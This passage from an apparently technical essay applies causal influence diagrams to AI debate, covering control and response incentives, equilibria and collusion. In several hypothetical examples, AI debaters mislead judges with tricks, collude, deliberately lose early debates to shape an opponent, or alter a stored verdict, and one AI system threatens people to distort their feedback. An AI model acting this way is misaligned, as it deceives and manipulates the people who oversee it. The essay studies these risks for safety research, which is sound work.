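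Such cases may be rare. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point to Meek's 1995 result that if a graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They thought this result could likely be adapted to incentives. Five years later, Carey wrote that no one had yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. Even if an incentive were proved to be present under almost all parameterisations, it could be negligible in some of them. If each percentage point of attendance were worth a thousandth of a point instead of half a point, the path through attendance would make a difference of only 0.03 points, and the definition would still count it.

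The test also depends on having the right arrows, and data may not be enough to find them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues show that two diagrams can give every outcome the same probability under every policy and still imply different incentives. In the lecturer's case, if we leave out the flu, attendance is always 80% in person and 50% online, and scores are always 80 and 75 respectively. These figures fit the original diagram, but they fit equally well a diagram with no arrow from attendance to score, where only the format affects scores. If we wrongly chose the second diagram, the test would rule out an incentive that exists. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider this less of a problem for AI systems, where many of the causal relationships follow directly from how developers design the agent and its objective.

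Even when we know how a machine works, we may still have to choose what to draw as the agent. In Carey's example, Q-learning, a system learns to estimate the reward that each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw an agent that maximises the actual reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to the reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on that state. If we draw an agent that maximises the estimate, that path disappears, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. The machine is the same in both drawings, and Carey notes that any harmful influence on the next state could be just as finely tuned to the system's objective.

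The theorems cover one decision by one agent. With several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on what happens at another. Carey's example is a lock that opens when two dials both show 9. The agent has a control incentive on the second dial if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because then the lock will stay shut whatever it does next. The test can still rule out an incentive at a given decision. If we treat every other decision as a chance node and find no path from the given decision through $X$ to a utility node, there is no control incentive on $X$ at that decision, whatever policy the agent follows at the others. Carey leaves a full analysis of several agents, each with its own utility, to future work.

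## Does the diagram show an incentive to steer the verdict, and is that an incentive to mislead?

In the debate diagram, every statement has a directed path through the verdict to its speaker's reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the verdict. This holds whether the judge tends to side with honest or dishonest debaters. The incentive is a reason to win, which a debater may do by informing the judge or by misleading them.

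None of the papers that prove the graphical test apply it to debate. The debate results below are derived from their theorem, and the win probabilities are hypothetical.

### Treating one statement as the only decision

The theorem covers one decision by one agent, but a debate has two agents who each decide several times. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes two ways to apply single-decision tests to larger problems. We can fix the policy for every decision except one, or treat an agent's whole policy as one large decision. The second approach works only with a single agent, and it doesn't show which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to.

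The first approach suits debate better. Suppose the two systems take turns making two statements each, and system 1 begins. To study system 1's opening statement, we give system 2 a fixed policy, as if it were an older model that developers had stopped training. System 2 still reads the transcript and replies, but its statements are now chance nodes, with a fixed probability for each possible reply given the transcript. We also fix the policy for system 1's second statement. System 1 then chooses only one factor in the formula for the probability of a whole debate, $\pi^1(a_1^1 \mid q)$.

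At least two paths now lead from the opening statement to system 1's reward:

$A_1^1 \to J \to R^1$

$A_1^1 \to A_1^2 \to J \to R^1$

Both paths pass through the verdict, and one also passes through the opponent's reply. By the theorem, the graph therefore admits a control incentive on the verdict and on the reply. The right-hand column below shows the same analysis for system 1's second statement.

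| Variable | Control incentive admitted at system 1's first statement | Control incentive admitted at system 1's second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | no | no |
| Opponent's first statement | yes | no |
| Opponent's second statement | yes | yes |
| Verdict | yes | yes |
| System 1's reward | yes | yes |
| Opponent's reward | no | no |

The opponent's first statement changes from "yes" to "no" because system 1 can't influence what its opponent has already said. In the last row, system 2's loss is a side effect of system 1 winning, like the lecturer's full car park. System 1 can't win unless system 2 loses, but that loss adds nothing to system 1's reward.

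A fixed opponent is only a starting point, because developers often train both debaters together and each may adapt to the other.

### Influence through the opponent's reply

System 1's incentive to influence the reply can lead it away from the argument the judge would prefer to read. Suppose system 1 can open with a plain argument or a dense one. The judge finds plain arguments more persuasive, but the opponent finds them easier to rebut.

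| | Plain argument | Dense argument |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the opponent finds a rebuttal | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability that system 1 wins after a rebuttal | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability that system 1 wins without a rebuttal | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Overall probability that system 1 wins | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The dense argument is the better choice for system 1. To find out how much of its success comes from the opponent's reply, we keep the dense argument but let the opponent find rebuttals as often as it would against the plain one. System 1 then wins with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.30$. This differs from the 0.65 it gets when the opponent responds to the dense argument as usual, so there is a control incentive on the reply. The dense argument lowers system 1's probability of winning by 0.20 because it puts the judge off, and raises it by 0.35 because the opponent finds rebuttals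 less often.

A dishonest debater might leave its opponent without a good reply by making an obfuscated argument. An honest debater can do so too, as Alice does in the prime-counting game by stating the true total. Both debaters have a control incentive on the reply, although only the dishonest one has confused its opponent.

### No route around the verdict

For the reply, the calculation separated two effects with opposite signs. For the verdict there is nothing to separate, because system 1's reward depends on the verdict alone. If the verdict behaves as though system 1 had made some other statement $d$, then so does the reward:

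$$R^1_{J_d} = R^1_d$$

Let $w(d)$ be the probability that system 1 wins if it makes statement $d$, given what it knows at that point. The definition of a control incentive compares $w(d)$ with the expected reward under an optimal policy, which is the highest value of $w$ available. There is therefore a control incentive on the verdict exactly when, in at least one situation that can arise in the debate,

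$$\max_d w(d) > \min_d w(d)$$

In other words, the incentive exists whenever the choice of statement can change the chance of winning, however slightly.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues also explain the definition by supposing that an agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable of interest, and the other affects it in every other way. The variable has a control incentive if the first copy affects the agent's utility. For the lecturer, both copies matter, because the lecture's format affects test scores through attendance and through replays. When the agent is a debater and the variable is the verdict, only the first copy matters, so the second could be random letters without reducing the debater's reward.

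The finding that debaters have a control incentive on the verdict is little more than a restatement of the rules of debate. Any agent whose decision affects its reward has a control incentive on that reward, and in debate the verdict determines the reward. A student has the same kind of incentive on an exam mark, and knowing this doesn't help us predict whether the student will study or cheat.

### Three judges on the same graph

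Suppose the question is whether a medicine works. One debater has argued that it does and has one statement left. The debater can describe all the trials fairly, or mislead the judge by mentioning only the successful ones. The opponent's policy is fixed, and the debater receives 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

The first judge looks up the trials and distrusts anyone who left some out. The second doesn't look anything up and prefers statements that report only successes. The third decided before reading the statement and is equally likely to side with either debater.

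| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the honest statement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of winning with the misleading statement | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Best statement | honest | misleading | either |
| Control incentive on the verdict | yes | yes | no |
| Gain if the debater could set the verdict directly | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the first judge, the optimal policy is to be honest. If the verdict were determined as though the debater had misled the judge, the chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, so there is a control incentive. With the second judge, the optimal policy is to mislead. If the verdict were determined as though the debater had been honest, the chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, so there is a control incentive too. With the third judge, the chance of winning is 0.5 under every policy, so every policy is optimal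 and there is no control incentive.

The first two judges reward opposite conduct, but the same graph describes both. More generally, if a judge gives an honest statement a chance $p$ of winning and a misleading one a chance $q$, the same graph also describes a judge who swaps the two numbers. Each judge creates a control incentive exactly when $p \neq q$, so either both do or neither does. Knowing that there is a control incentive on the verdict therefore can't tell us whether the judge rewards honest or misleading statements.

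The third judge still leaves the debater with an intervention incentive, because setting the verdict directly would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues suggest that an intervention incentive on a variable downstream of an agent's decision is a sign that the agent may use the decision to control that variable. That inference would be wrong for the third judge, because the debater would like to control the verdict but no statement lets it do so. Conversely, if the honest statement won every time and the misleading one only sometimes, the debater would have a control incentive on the verdict but no intervention incentive, because it would gain nothing from setting the verdict directly.

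The gains in the last row of the table matter if the diagram omits a way for a debater to change the verdict. For example, a computer has to store the verdict, and a debater that could alter the stored verdict would gain most with the third judge, whom it cannot influence by arguing. So developers have a reason to protect the stored verdict even if they trust the judge.

### When one judge rewards both kinds of conduct

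Real judges may not fit just one of these types. Suppose a judge can look up the trials for only half of the medicines. This judge behaves like the first judge when the trial records are public and like the second when they aren't, and the debater can tell from the question which case applies.

| Policy | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.60 |
| Always misleading | 0.50 |
| Honest if the records are public, misleading otherwise | 0.75 |

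A developer who compared only the first two policies would find that honesty wins more often. But the optimal policy misleads the judge in half of all debates, the half where the judge has no other way to find out the truth. The definition of a control incentive doesn't separate these situations, because it requires only one context where the choice of statement matters.

In other cases, even a complete description of the judge doesn't determine what an optimal debater will do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that scores 1 whenever a user watches what it shows. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and the system knows which. The user will watch anything in the preferred genre, and also anything addictive. Always showing the preferred genre, which is helpful, and always showing addictive content, which is manipulative,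 are therefore both optimal policies. If addictive content did not tempt the user, only the helpful policy would be optimal, although the graph would be the same.

A judge could create the same kind of tie by accepting either a valid proof or a quotation from a famous expert. The debater would have a control incentive on the verdict, since anything else it said would lose, but no reason to prefer the proof to the quotation. It might learn to use whichever one it tried first.

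Asking what the debater intends doesn't help, because, as Ward and colleagues also prove, intent has the same graphical test as a control incentive.

### Is any incentive on the judge a warning sign?

A more cautious reader might say that an AI system should have no incentive to influence its supervisor in any direction. Work on other systems supports this view. Carey's thesis describes a wide class of safety worries in which an agent has a control incentive on some "delicate" variable. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* uses "delicate" for parts of the environment that are hard to define a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, such as users' preferences. It favours agents with no systematic incentive to manipulate people's preferences over agents with an incentive to encourage the right ones.

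The verdict seems to fit this description. Developers want to use debate for questions whose answers they can't check, so they can't easily write down a reward for a correct verdict. Human judges can also be manipulated, though how easily depends on the judge and the question.

But by this standard, the third judge is the safest of the three, because it alone gives the debater no control incentive. It is also useless, because its verdict is equally likely to go either way whatever the debater says. Such a verdict can't train the debater to argue well, and a user learns nothing from who won. A developer who wanted only to remove the control incentive could replace the first judge, which rewards honesty, with a coin toss.

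Many control incentives are harmless or even desirable. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot, who has an incentive to move to a safe altitude. Carey also discusses a recommender system that can gain clicks by influencing its users' opinions, and a redesign that rewards it for the clicks users would have made if its posts had not changed their opinions. The redesign removes the control incentive on users' opinions but leaves one on the hypothetical clicks. Carey points out that because of this remaining incentive, the system still delivers content people want.

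A narrower warning would concern the judge's standards, meaning how the judge weighs different kinds of evidence. We could give these a node of their own:

statement → standards → verdict → reward

The graph admits a control incentive on the judge's standards, and this kind of influence looks closer to manipulation. One debater might persuade the judge that famous experts are never wrong, and then quote one. Another might explain why small trials often give misleading results, and then point out that its opponent's trial had only twelve patients. Both change the judge's standards to win, but the second leaves the judge better able to decide the next case. The more detailed graph shows another place where a debater may have influence, and the result there is also neutral between informing and misleading the judge.

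The absence of a control incentive doesn't make a variable safe, since an agent may still change it as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman add in *Counterfactual control incentives* that if the variable shares information with others that do matter to the agent, the agent can learn to behave as though it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Suppose the judge in the medicine debate may buy some of the medicine afterward. The purchase doesn't affect the debater's reward, so the debater has no control incentive on it. But a misleading statement that wins the judge's vote is also likely to persuade the judge to buy the medicine.

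The graph does not rule out an incentive to mislead the judge. If the path from the debaters' statements through the verdict to their reward were missing, there would be no such incentive with any judge, but debate includes that path. Any assurance that the debaters will be honest therefore has to come from evidence about the judges and about what the debaters can say to them.

The second part of that evidence may change as debaters improve. With the first judge, a debater that has only two statements to choose from should be honest, but a more capable debater can choose from thousands. Suppose that each misleading statement has an independent 1% chance of exploiting a weakness in the judge and so winning more often than the best honest statement. A debater that can compare 10 misleading statements has about a 10% chance of finding one that does, and a debater that can compare 300 has about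 a 95% chance.

This calculation shows how a judge who rewards honesty in a weak debater could end up rewarding deception in a stronger one, even though the arrows in the diagram stay the same. It doesn't show that strong debaters will mislead their judges, because it leaves out two effects that favor debate. A debater that searches more widely should also find better honest arguments, and a capable opponent may expose the misleading ones.

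## What changes when both debaters optimise?

The test for a control incentive covers one agent, so applying it to a debater means fixing the opponent's policy. In training, the opponent may be learning too. In the earlier example, a debater won 65% of the time with a dense argument and 50% with a plain one, because its opponent rarely rebutted the dense one. Suppose the opponent then trains on dense arguments until it rebuts them as often as plain ones. The dense argument then wins only 30% of the time, and the debater should switch to the plain one.

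The debater's best argument and its incentives both change, although the graph and the judge stay the same. A rebuttal is now equally likely whichever argument the debater chooses, so the debater no longer has a control incentive on the opponent's reply. It still has one on the verdict, because its choice of argument still changes its chance of winning.

### Diagrams with more than one agent

In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published a theory of multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. The 2019 debate diagram is a diagram of this kind. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues noted that such diagrams can model interacting agents, but they did not work out how the debaters would adapt to each other.

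The standard way to do so is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Write $V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$ for agent $i$'s expected utility when it follows the policy $\pi^i$ and the others follow the policies $\pi^{-i}$. At an equilibrium, for every agent $i$ and every other policy $\rho$ that it could follow,

$$V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \;\ge\; V^i(\rho, \pi^{-i})$$

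An equilibrium always exists if every agent remembers its earlier decisions and what it knew when it made them, as a debater with access to the transcript does, but training isn't guaranteed to reach one.

Koller and Milch also gave a graphical test for whether one decision is *strategically relevant* to another. Roughly, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain, this means the policy used at the first decision affects which policy is best at the second. In a debate with alternating turns, the opponent's policy for replying is relevant to the opening statement. In the 2019 diagram, the policy for the opening statement isn't relevant to the reply, because whoever speaks last has read everything and doesn't need to know the policy that produced it. So in principle we could solve the debate backwards, by finding the best closing statement for every possible transcript, then the best statement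 before that, and so on.

This stops working if one debater knows something that the other can't see. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use the example of a worker who is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. What the firm can infer from a degree depends on which workers get one, and whether a degree is worth getting depends on how the firm treats graduates, so neither policy can be worked out before the other. A debater is in the firm's position when only its opponent has read a medical trial and it must guess why the opponent never mentions the results.

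### A game of plain arguments and tricks

A small game shows how the true answer can fare when both debaters optimise. Debater 1 defends the true answer and debater 2 defends a false one. Each chooses, at the same time, whether to argue plainly or add a persuasive trick, such as a moving but irrelevant anecdote. The table gives hypothetical probabilities that debater 1 wins.

| | Debater 2 argues plainly | Debater 2 uses a trick |
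|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 argues plainly | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Debater 1 uses a trick | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The winner receives 1 and the loser 0, so the game is constant-sum, with expected rewards that always add up to 1. Using a trick raises debater 1's expected reward from 0.80 to 0.90 if debater 2 doesn't use one, and from 0.50 to 0.75 if debater 2 does. Debater 2 also does better with a trick in either case, because it lowers debater 1's expected reward from 0.80 to 0.50 or from 0.90 to 0.75. The only equilibrium is for both to use tricks, and the truth then wins 75% of the time.

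At equilibrium, debater 1 wins with probability 0.75 and debater 2 with probability 0.25. If only debater 1 switched to arguing plainly, its probability of winning would fall to 0.50. If only debater 2 switched, its probability would fall to 0.10. Both therefore have a control incentive on the verdict, and both act on it by using tricks. Because these tricks push the judge in opposite directions, the truth wins only five percentage points less often than if both had argued plainly.

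How well the two debaters' tricks offset each other depends on the judge. Let $v$ be the probability that debater 1 wins when both use tricks. For any $v$ between 0.5 and 0.9, both using tricks is still the only equilibrium. The truth wins barely more than half of the debates at $v = 0.55$, but at $v = 0.85$ it wins more often than in a debate without tricks. Giving up its trick while the other debater keeps theirs would lower debater 1's chance of winning by $v - 0.5$ and debater 2's by $0.9 - v$. These losses always add up to 0.4, so a change in $v$ can shift the incentive to use tricks from one debater to the other but can't remove it from both.

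The debaters won't agree to stop using tricks either. Debater 1 would prefer a debate without them, but debater 2 would then win 20% of the time instead of 25%, so someone would have to enforce a ban.

In other games, the formal incentive disappears at an equilibrium even though both debaters are still trying to win. Suppose debater 2 can put a false claim in either a statistic or a quotation, and debater 1 has time to check only one of them. Debater 1 wins with probability 0.9 if it checks the false claim and 0.3 if it doesn't. At the equilibrium, each debater chooses between the statistic and the quotation with equal probability, and debater 1 wins with probability 0.6 whichever it checks. Since its choice doesn't affect its chance of winning, it has no control incentive on the verdict. The same is true of debater 2. But if debater 2 put the false claim in the statistic 60% of the time,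 debater 1 would win with probability 0.66 by checking the statistic and 0.54 by checking the quotation, so it would have a control incentive again. Debater 1 would also have one at the equilibrium if it had a worse option, such as conceding.

In these games, debater 1 always has the true answer, so debater 1's win rate is also how often the true answer wins. If the debaters instead choose their own answers and the rules treat them alike, each wins half of the time on average at any equilibrium. This would be so whether both always told the truth or both always gave the same false answer because the judge liked it.

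### Changing the judge before or after training

Hammond and colleagues extended multi-agent influence diagrams into *causal games*, in which the arrows represent cause and effect, so the diagrams can be used to work out what an outside change would do. With several agents, the effect depends on when the change happens. The agents can adapt to a change made before they choose their policies, but one made afterwards leaves those policies as they were.

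The main case study is home insurance in the UK, where firms charged new customers less than existing ones and the regulator proposed banning this. In a simplified model with two firms, new customers paid £206 and renewing customers £244 before the ban. Knowing the ban was coming, the firms set single prices of £288 and £250, and the average customer ended up £28.88 worse off. When the researchers also removed the cost of switching firms, both prices settled at £224 and the average customer was £20 better off than at the start.

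Suppose a dishonest debater has two tricks, one that wins 50% of its debates and one that wins 45%. Developers repair the judge by teaching it to recognise the first trick, which then wins only 10%. Against the existing debater, the repair lowers the dishonest win rate by 40 percentage points. After the debater retrains and switches to the second trick, the reduction is 5 points.

Hammond and colleagues assumed that either all agents know about a change when they choose their policies or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to know about some changes and not others. This would cover a debate in which developers retrain only one debater on the repaired judge. The debaters may also disagree about the game, for example if only one of them realises that the judge can recognise a trick. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information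 MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward) extends the diagrams to agents with different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs.

### How far the theory of incentives reaches

These papers provide ways to describe a debate between two optimisers, but they don't provide a graphical test for control incentives in such a debate. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues wrote that existing work on incentives was limited to the "single-agent, single-decision setting". They hoped causal games would help to generalise that work, but warned that doing so was "by no means trivial".

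In a game, information can harm the agent that receives it. An agent on its own never does worse by learning something before it decides, because it can ignore what it learns. In a game, other agents may know that it has the information and respond differently. Suppose a judge thinks a medicine is 60% likely to work and votes for the likelier side. If nobody can see the trial records, the debater who argues that the medicine works always wins. Now suppose this debater can read the records and show them to the judge, and the judge knows this. The judge will take silence to mean that the records are bad, so the debater wins only when the medicine works, 60% of the time. Access makes the debater worse off, although the verdict is now always right.

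A policy can also influence statements made before it is used. When a debater makes its second statement, it has no control incentive on what its opponent has already said. But an opponent trained against a debater that checks every quotation will learn not to invent any. The debater's policy has then changed the opponent's first statement, although no arrow runs from the debater's second statement to the opponent's first. Hammond and colleagues represent this influence by adding a node for each agent's policy at each decision, with arrows between policies that are relevant to each other.

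Everitt, Ortega and colleagues planned a theory for this setting. They called their 2019 paper "Part I" and listed a forthcoming Part II on "Multi-Action and Multi-Agent Settings with Perfect Recall", but it doesn't seem to have appeared. Several of these researchers belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose publication list has entries up to 2024 but no Part II. The list marks Part I as superseded by the 2021 paper *Agent Incentives*, which covers only a single decision. The list does include a complete test for the value of information when one agent makes several decisions, as well as work on equilibria in multi-agent diagrams and on deception.

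More recent work still relies on the single-decision theorem. *MONA* (2025), which studies a way of training agents to plan only one step ahead, quotes the theorem and applies it to one action at a time. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) report in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* that models combining causality and game theory have had few practical applications.

For now, an analyst can find an equilibrium, fix every policy but one and apply the single-agent definition, as in the game of tricks. If a game has several equilibria, the result may depend on which one the analyst uses. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an incentive is present in all the equilibria or only in some.

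### A helper for the judge, and the risk of collusion

In a 2023 post about reward hacking, members of the Causal Incentives Working Group drew a diagram for a family of methods that includes debate. In the diagram, a person gives feedback to an AI system learning a task, and a second AI system, the helper, advises the person. The helper might point out that a convincing summary contains an error, or warn that the learning system is trying to manipulate the person.

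The researchers think this may make deception harder. But a directed path still runs from the learning system's behaviour through the person's preferences to the feedback, so the graph still admits a control incentive on those preferences. The learning system also gains an incentive to deceive the helper, because the helper's advice affects the feedback. In a debate, each debater acts as a helper against the other, and the corresponding incentive is on the opponent's reply.

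They also worry that the helper and the learning system might stop opposing each other and manipulate the person together. Whether both would benefit depends on the goals they learned in training. Two debaters who care only about the verdict cannot both gain from colluding, because whatever one wins the other loses, so they would have a reason to collude only if they both wanted something else as well.

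Even a small reduction in reward for using tricks can give both debaters a reason to agree not to use them. In the game of tricks, suppose that preparing a trick reduces a debater's reward by 0.08. Each debater still does better with a trick whatever the other does. But if both use tricks, their expected rewards are 0.67 and 0.17, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 if both argue plainly. The agreement would also raise the truth's chance of winning from 75% to 80%. Debaters could similarly gain from agreeing not to check each other's claims if checking reduced their rewards, but this would deprive the judge of the rebuttals that debate relies on.

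Whether the debaters could keep such an agreement without enforcement may depend on how they reason. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its own decision causes, so it treats the other debater's choice as given and uses the trick. An agent that follows *functional decision theory* chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If the debaters are copies of one model, such an agent may cooperate because it expects its copy to make the same choice.

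Influence diagrams assume that agents follow causal decision theory, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues listed as a limitation in 2019. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) add policy nodes to the diagrams to describe several decision theories. They point out that agents following different theories will face different incentives, but leave the analysis of those incentives to later work. An analysis that assumes causal decision theory could therefore miss collusion between two copies of a model.

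### Influencing what another system learns

An AI system may also influence a person in order to change what a different AI system learns from that person. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams that make vaccines. Each team consists of a person and an AI system with the same reward,

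$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1 - \theta_j) N_2$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of vaccines of each type and $\theta_j$ says how much team $j$ values the first type. Only the person knows $\theta_j$, so the AI system has to infer it from what people say. The systems can make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One system can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the best response for the person on the other team is to give in and withhold honest feedback. That person's own AI system then can't learn what they want.

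As a remedy, Ward and colleagues propose having the systems assume that people want similar things. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to either team, and making 90 of the first type is worth $90\theta_j$, which exceeds 50 only if $\theta_j$ is above 5/9. If the two people prefer different types, one value of $\theta$ is above ½ and the other is below it. If the values also differ by less than 1/18, neither preference is strong enough to make 90 of one type the better choice. The threatening system therefore learns something about its own reward from the other person's honest answer, and does better to listen than to threaten.

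In a comment on Ward's (2022) informal summary, Rohin Shah objected that this could only be temporary. He argued that once the system has learned all it can about its reward, it has no more reason to listen and will start to manipulate. Ward had already listed this problem, along with the possibility that people's values are not similar, and replied that the approach was still "the right type of solution".

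The summary also distinguishes harmful influence from helpful influence. At an equilibrium, an agent has an *influence incentive* on a variable if the variable would have been different had the agent followed a worse policy, no matter how the other agents best responded. When the variable is another agent's action, Ward calls this a manipulation incentive if the influence leaves that agent worse off and a cooperation incentive if it leaves that agent better off.

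To apply this to a judge, we have to draw the judge as an agent that wants to reach the correct verdict. Suppose the judge responds to tricks as in the table. Debater 2's trick lowers the judge's accuracy from 90% to 75%, so debater 2 has a manipulation incentive. Debater 1's trick raises it from 50% to 75%, so debater 1 has a cooperation incentive, even though both tricks are irrelevant anecdotes. The definition classifies influence by whether it helps the judge reach the correct verdict, regardless of whether the argument is good.

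Debate also has a route like the one in the vaccine example, because the verdict trains the loser as well as the winner. Over a series of debates there is a path

verdict → opponent's reward → opponent's next policy → next verdict → own reward

If training rewards a debater for each debate separately, later verdicts don't count towards the reward it is maximising, so it gains nothing from influencing them through what its opponent learns. A debater that maximised its wins over the whole series could gain by losing some early debates on purpose, if that taught its opponent to rely on a weak argument.

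## When does a debater have a reason to respond to the truth?

To tell whether a debater is responding to the truth, we need to ask whether it would say something else if the truth were different. Suppose a debater argues that a medicine works, and would have argued the same if every trial had failed. It isn't responding to the truth, even if the medicine does work. We can't detect this by finding a control incentive on the verdict, because that incentive is present whether the debater wins by informing the judge or by misleading them.

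Answering this question requires a variable for the truth, which the 2019 diagram lacks, and a definition of what it means for a decision to depend on a variable. Carey and colleagues gave that definition in 2020, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues refined the graphical test for it in 2021. The results for debate below are again derived from their theorems, with hypothetical numbers.

### Response incentives

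The lecturer choosing a format knows how many graduate students are in the class. Graduate students may attend more reliably than others, so the best format may depend on their number. The paper reviews don't help with the decision, and the lecturer can't find out about student illness in advance, so only the number of graduate students can have a response incentive.

Formally, a policy *responds* to a variable $X$ if forcing $X$ to some value $x$ would change the decision, for at least one setting $\varepsilon$ of the random inputs:

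$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

An agent has a *response incentive* on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. If even one optimal policy ignores $X$, the agent can do equally well without responding to it, so it has no response incentive.

An agent can have a response incentive on $X$ without observing $X$. The calorie recommender observes only a step count, but for the walker, its single optimal policy depends on that count. A change in physical activity can change the step count and therefore the recommendation, so the system has a response incentive on physical activity.

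Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. Developers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but a university doesn't want its admissions software to respond to an applicant's race. In debate, developers hope that debaters respond to the truth.

### Which observations can matter

Like the test for intervention incentives, the graphical test for response incentives first removes observations that can't help the agent. To find them, it uses *d-separation*, a rule for deciding from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what we already know. The rule looks at every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path can carry information unless something on it blocks it:

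- In a chain, such as physical activity → step count → distance estimate, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Someone who knows the step count learns nothing more about activity from the estimate.
- In a fork, such as step count ← physical activity → fitness, knowing the middle variable also blocks the path.
- In a collider, such as student illness → attendance ← graduate students, the path is blocked until we learn the middle variable or something it affects. Illness and the number of graduate students are unrelated, but if attendance is low in a class full of graduate students, illness becomes more likely.

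If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated.

An observation is *requisite* unless it is d-separated from all the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. For the calorie recommender, the step count is requisite but the distance estimate is not.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a single-decision graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path still runs from $X$ to the decision after we delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations. Without such a path, $X$ can affect the decision only through nonrequisite observations. Any optimal policy can be changed to treat those observations as fixed. The lecturer, for example, could always act as though the paper reviews had been good. The changed policy is still optimal because, given everything else the agent knows, those observations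 give no further information about utility. Since the changed policy does not respond to $X$, there is no response incentive on $X$.

### When the truth reaches the judge only through words

Let $T$ be the correct answer, either *a* or *b*. Suppose first that the question doesn't determine $T$, for example because it asks how a coin landed inside a closed box. The debaters have looked in the box, but the judge never will. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin is never revealed. The diagram shows why if we add an information link from $T$ to every statement but no arrow from $T$ to the verdict.

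Consider first a lone adviser with no opponent, an arrangement called consultancy:

$T$ ⇢ statement → $J$ → reward

The adviser and the judge also both see the question. The only path from $T$ to the reward is a chain through the statement, which blocks the path because it is the adviser's own decision. $T$ is therefore nonrequisite, and there is no response incentive on it with any judge. If the judge believes "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 50% of the time, the adviser should say "heads" however the coin landed. If the judge believes both equally often, telling the truth is optimal, but so is ignoring the coin.

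When an adviser speaks twice, checking whether $T$ is requisite takes an extra step. $T$ is nonrequisite at the second statement but looks requisite at the first, because a path now runs from $T$ through the second statement to the verdict. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, show how to handle such cases when one agent makes several decisions and remembers what it knew. We delete one nonrequisite link, check the new graph, and repeat until no nonrequisite links remain. Here, deleting the link from $T$ to the second statement makes $T$ nonrequisite at the first as well. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) had already proved that an observation has no value if its link is removed in this way. Van Merwijk and colleagues add the converse for chance nodes, showing that if the link remains, observing the node has value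 in at least one parameterisation.

Now add an opponent. Debater 1 says how the coin landed, and debater 2 either objects or stays silent. Debater 1 wins with probability 0.2 after an objection and 0.7 after silence. Suppose debater 2 follows a fixed, honest policy of objecting only to false claims. Debater 1 then wins with probability 0.7 by telling the truth and 0.2 by lying, so every optimal policy responds to $T$. In the graph, the path that makes this possible is

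$T$ → debater 2's statement → $J$ → debater 1's reward

It is open because debater 1 has to speak before hearing debater 2.

Debater 2, by contrast, has no response incentive on $T$. It has read debater 1's statement and chooses its own, so every path from $T$ to its reward is blocked at one of the two statements. Its honest policy isn't optimal either. When debater 1 tells the truth, debater 2 wins with probability 0.3 by staying silent but 0.8 by objecting. If training teaches debater 2 to object every time, debater 1 wins with probability 0.2 whatever it says, so it has no reason to tell the truth either.

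This result for the last speaker assumes that the earlier speaker has no private knowledge about the judge. Suppose only debater 1 knows whether the judge likes statistics, and it tells the truth only to judges who do. Debater 2 can then compare debater 1's claim with the coin to learn what the judge likes. Debater 1's statement is a collider here, and observing it opens a path from $T$ to the judge's tastes.

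Without such private knowledge, the same reasoning works for a debate of any length. For each possible transcript, the last speaker has a best closing statement that doesn't depend on $T$. Once it follows that policy, we can delete the link from $T$ to the closing statement. The previous speaker is then in the same position, because every remaining path from $T$ to its reward passes through statements that it has read or is about to make. We can continue back to the opening statement. If system 1 speaks first, system 2 speaks last and they alternate through $n$ statements, system 1's chance of winning is

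$$W(q) = \max_{s_1}\,\min_{s_2}\cdots\max_{s_{n-1}}\,\min_{s_n}\; P(J=1 \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

$T$ appears nowhere in this formula. There is therefore an equilibrium in which neither debater responds to the truth.

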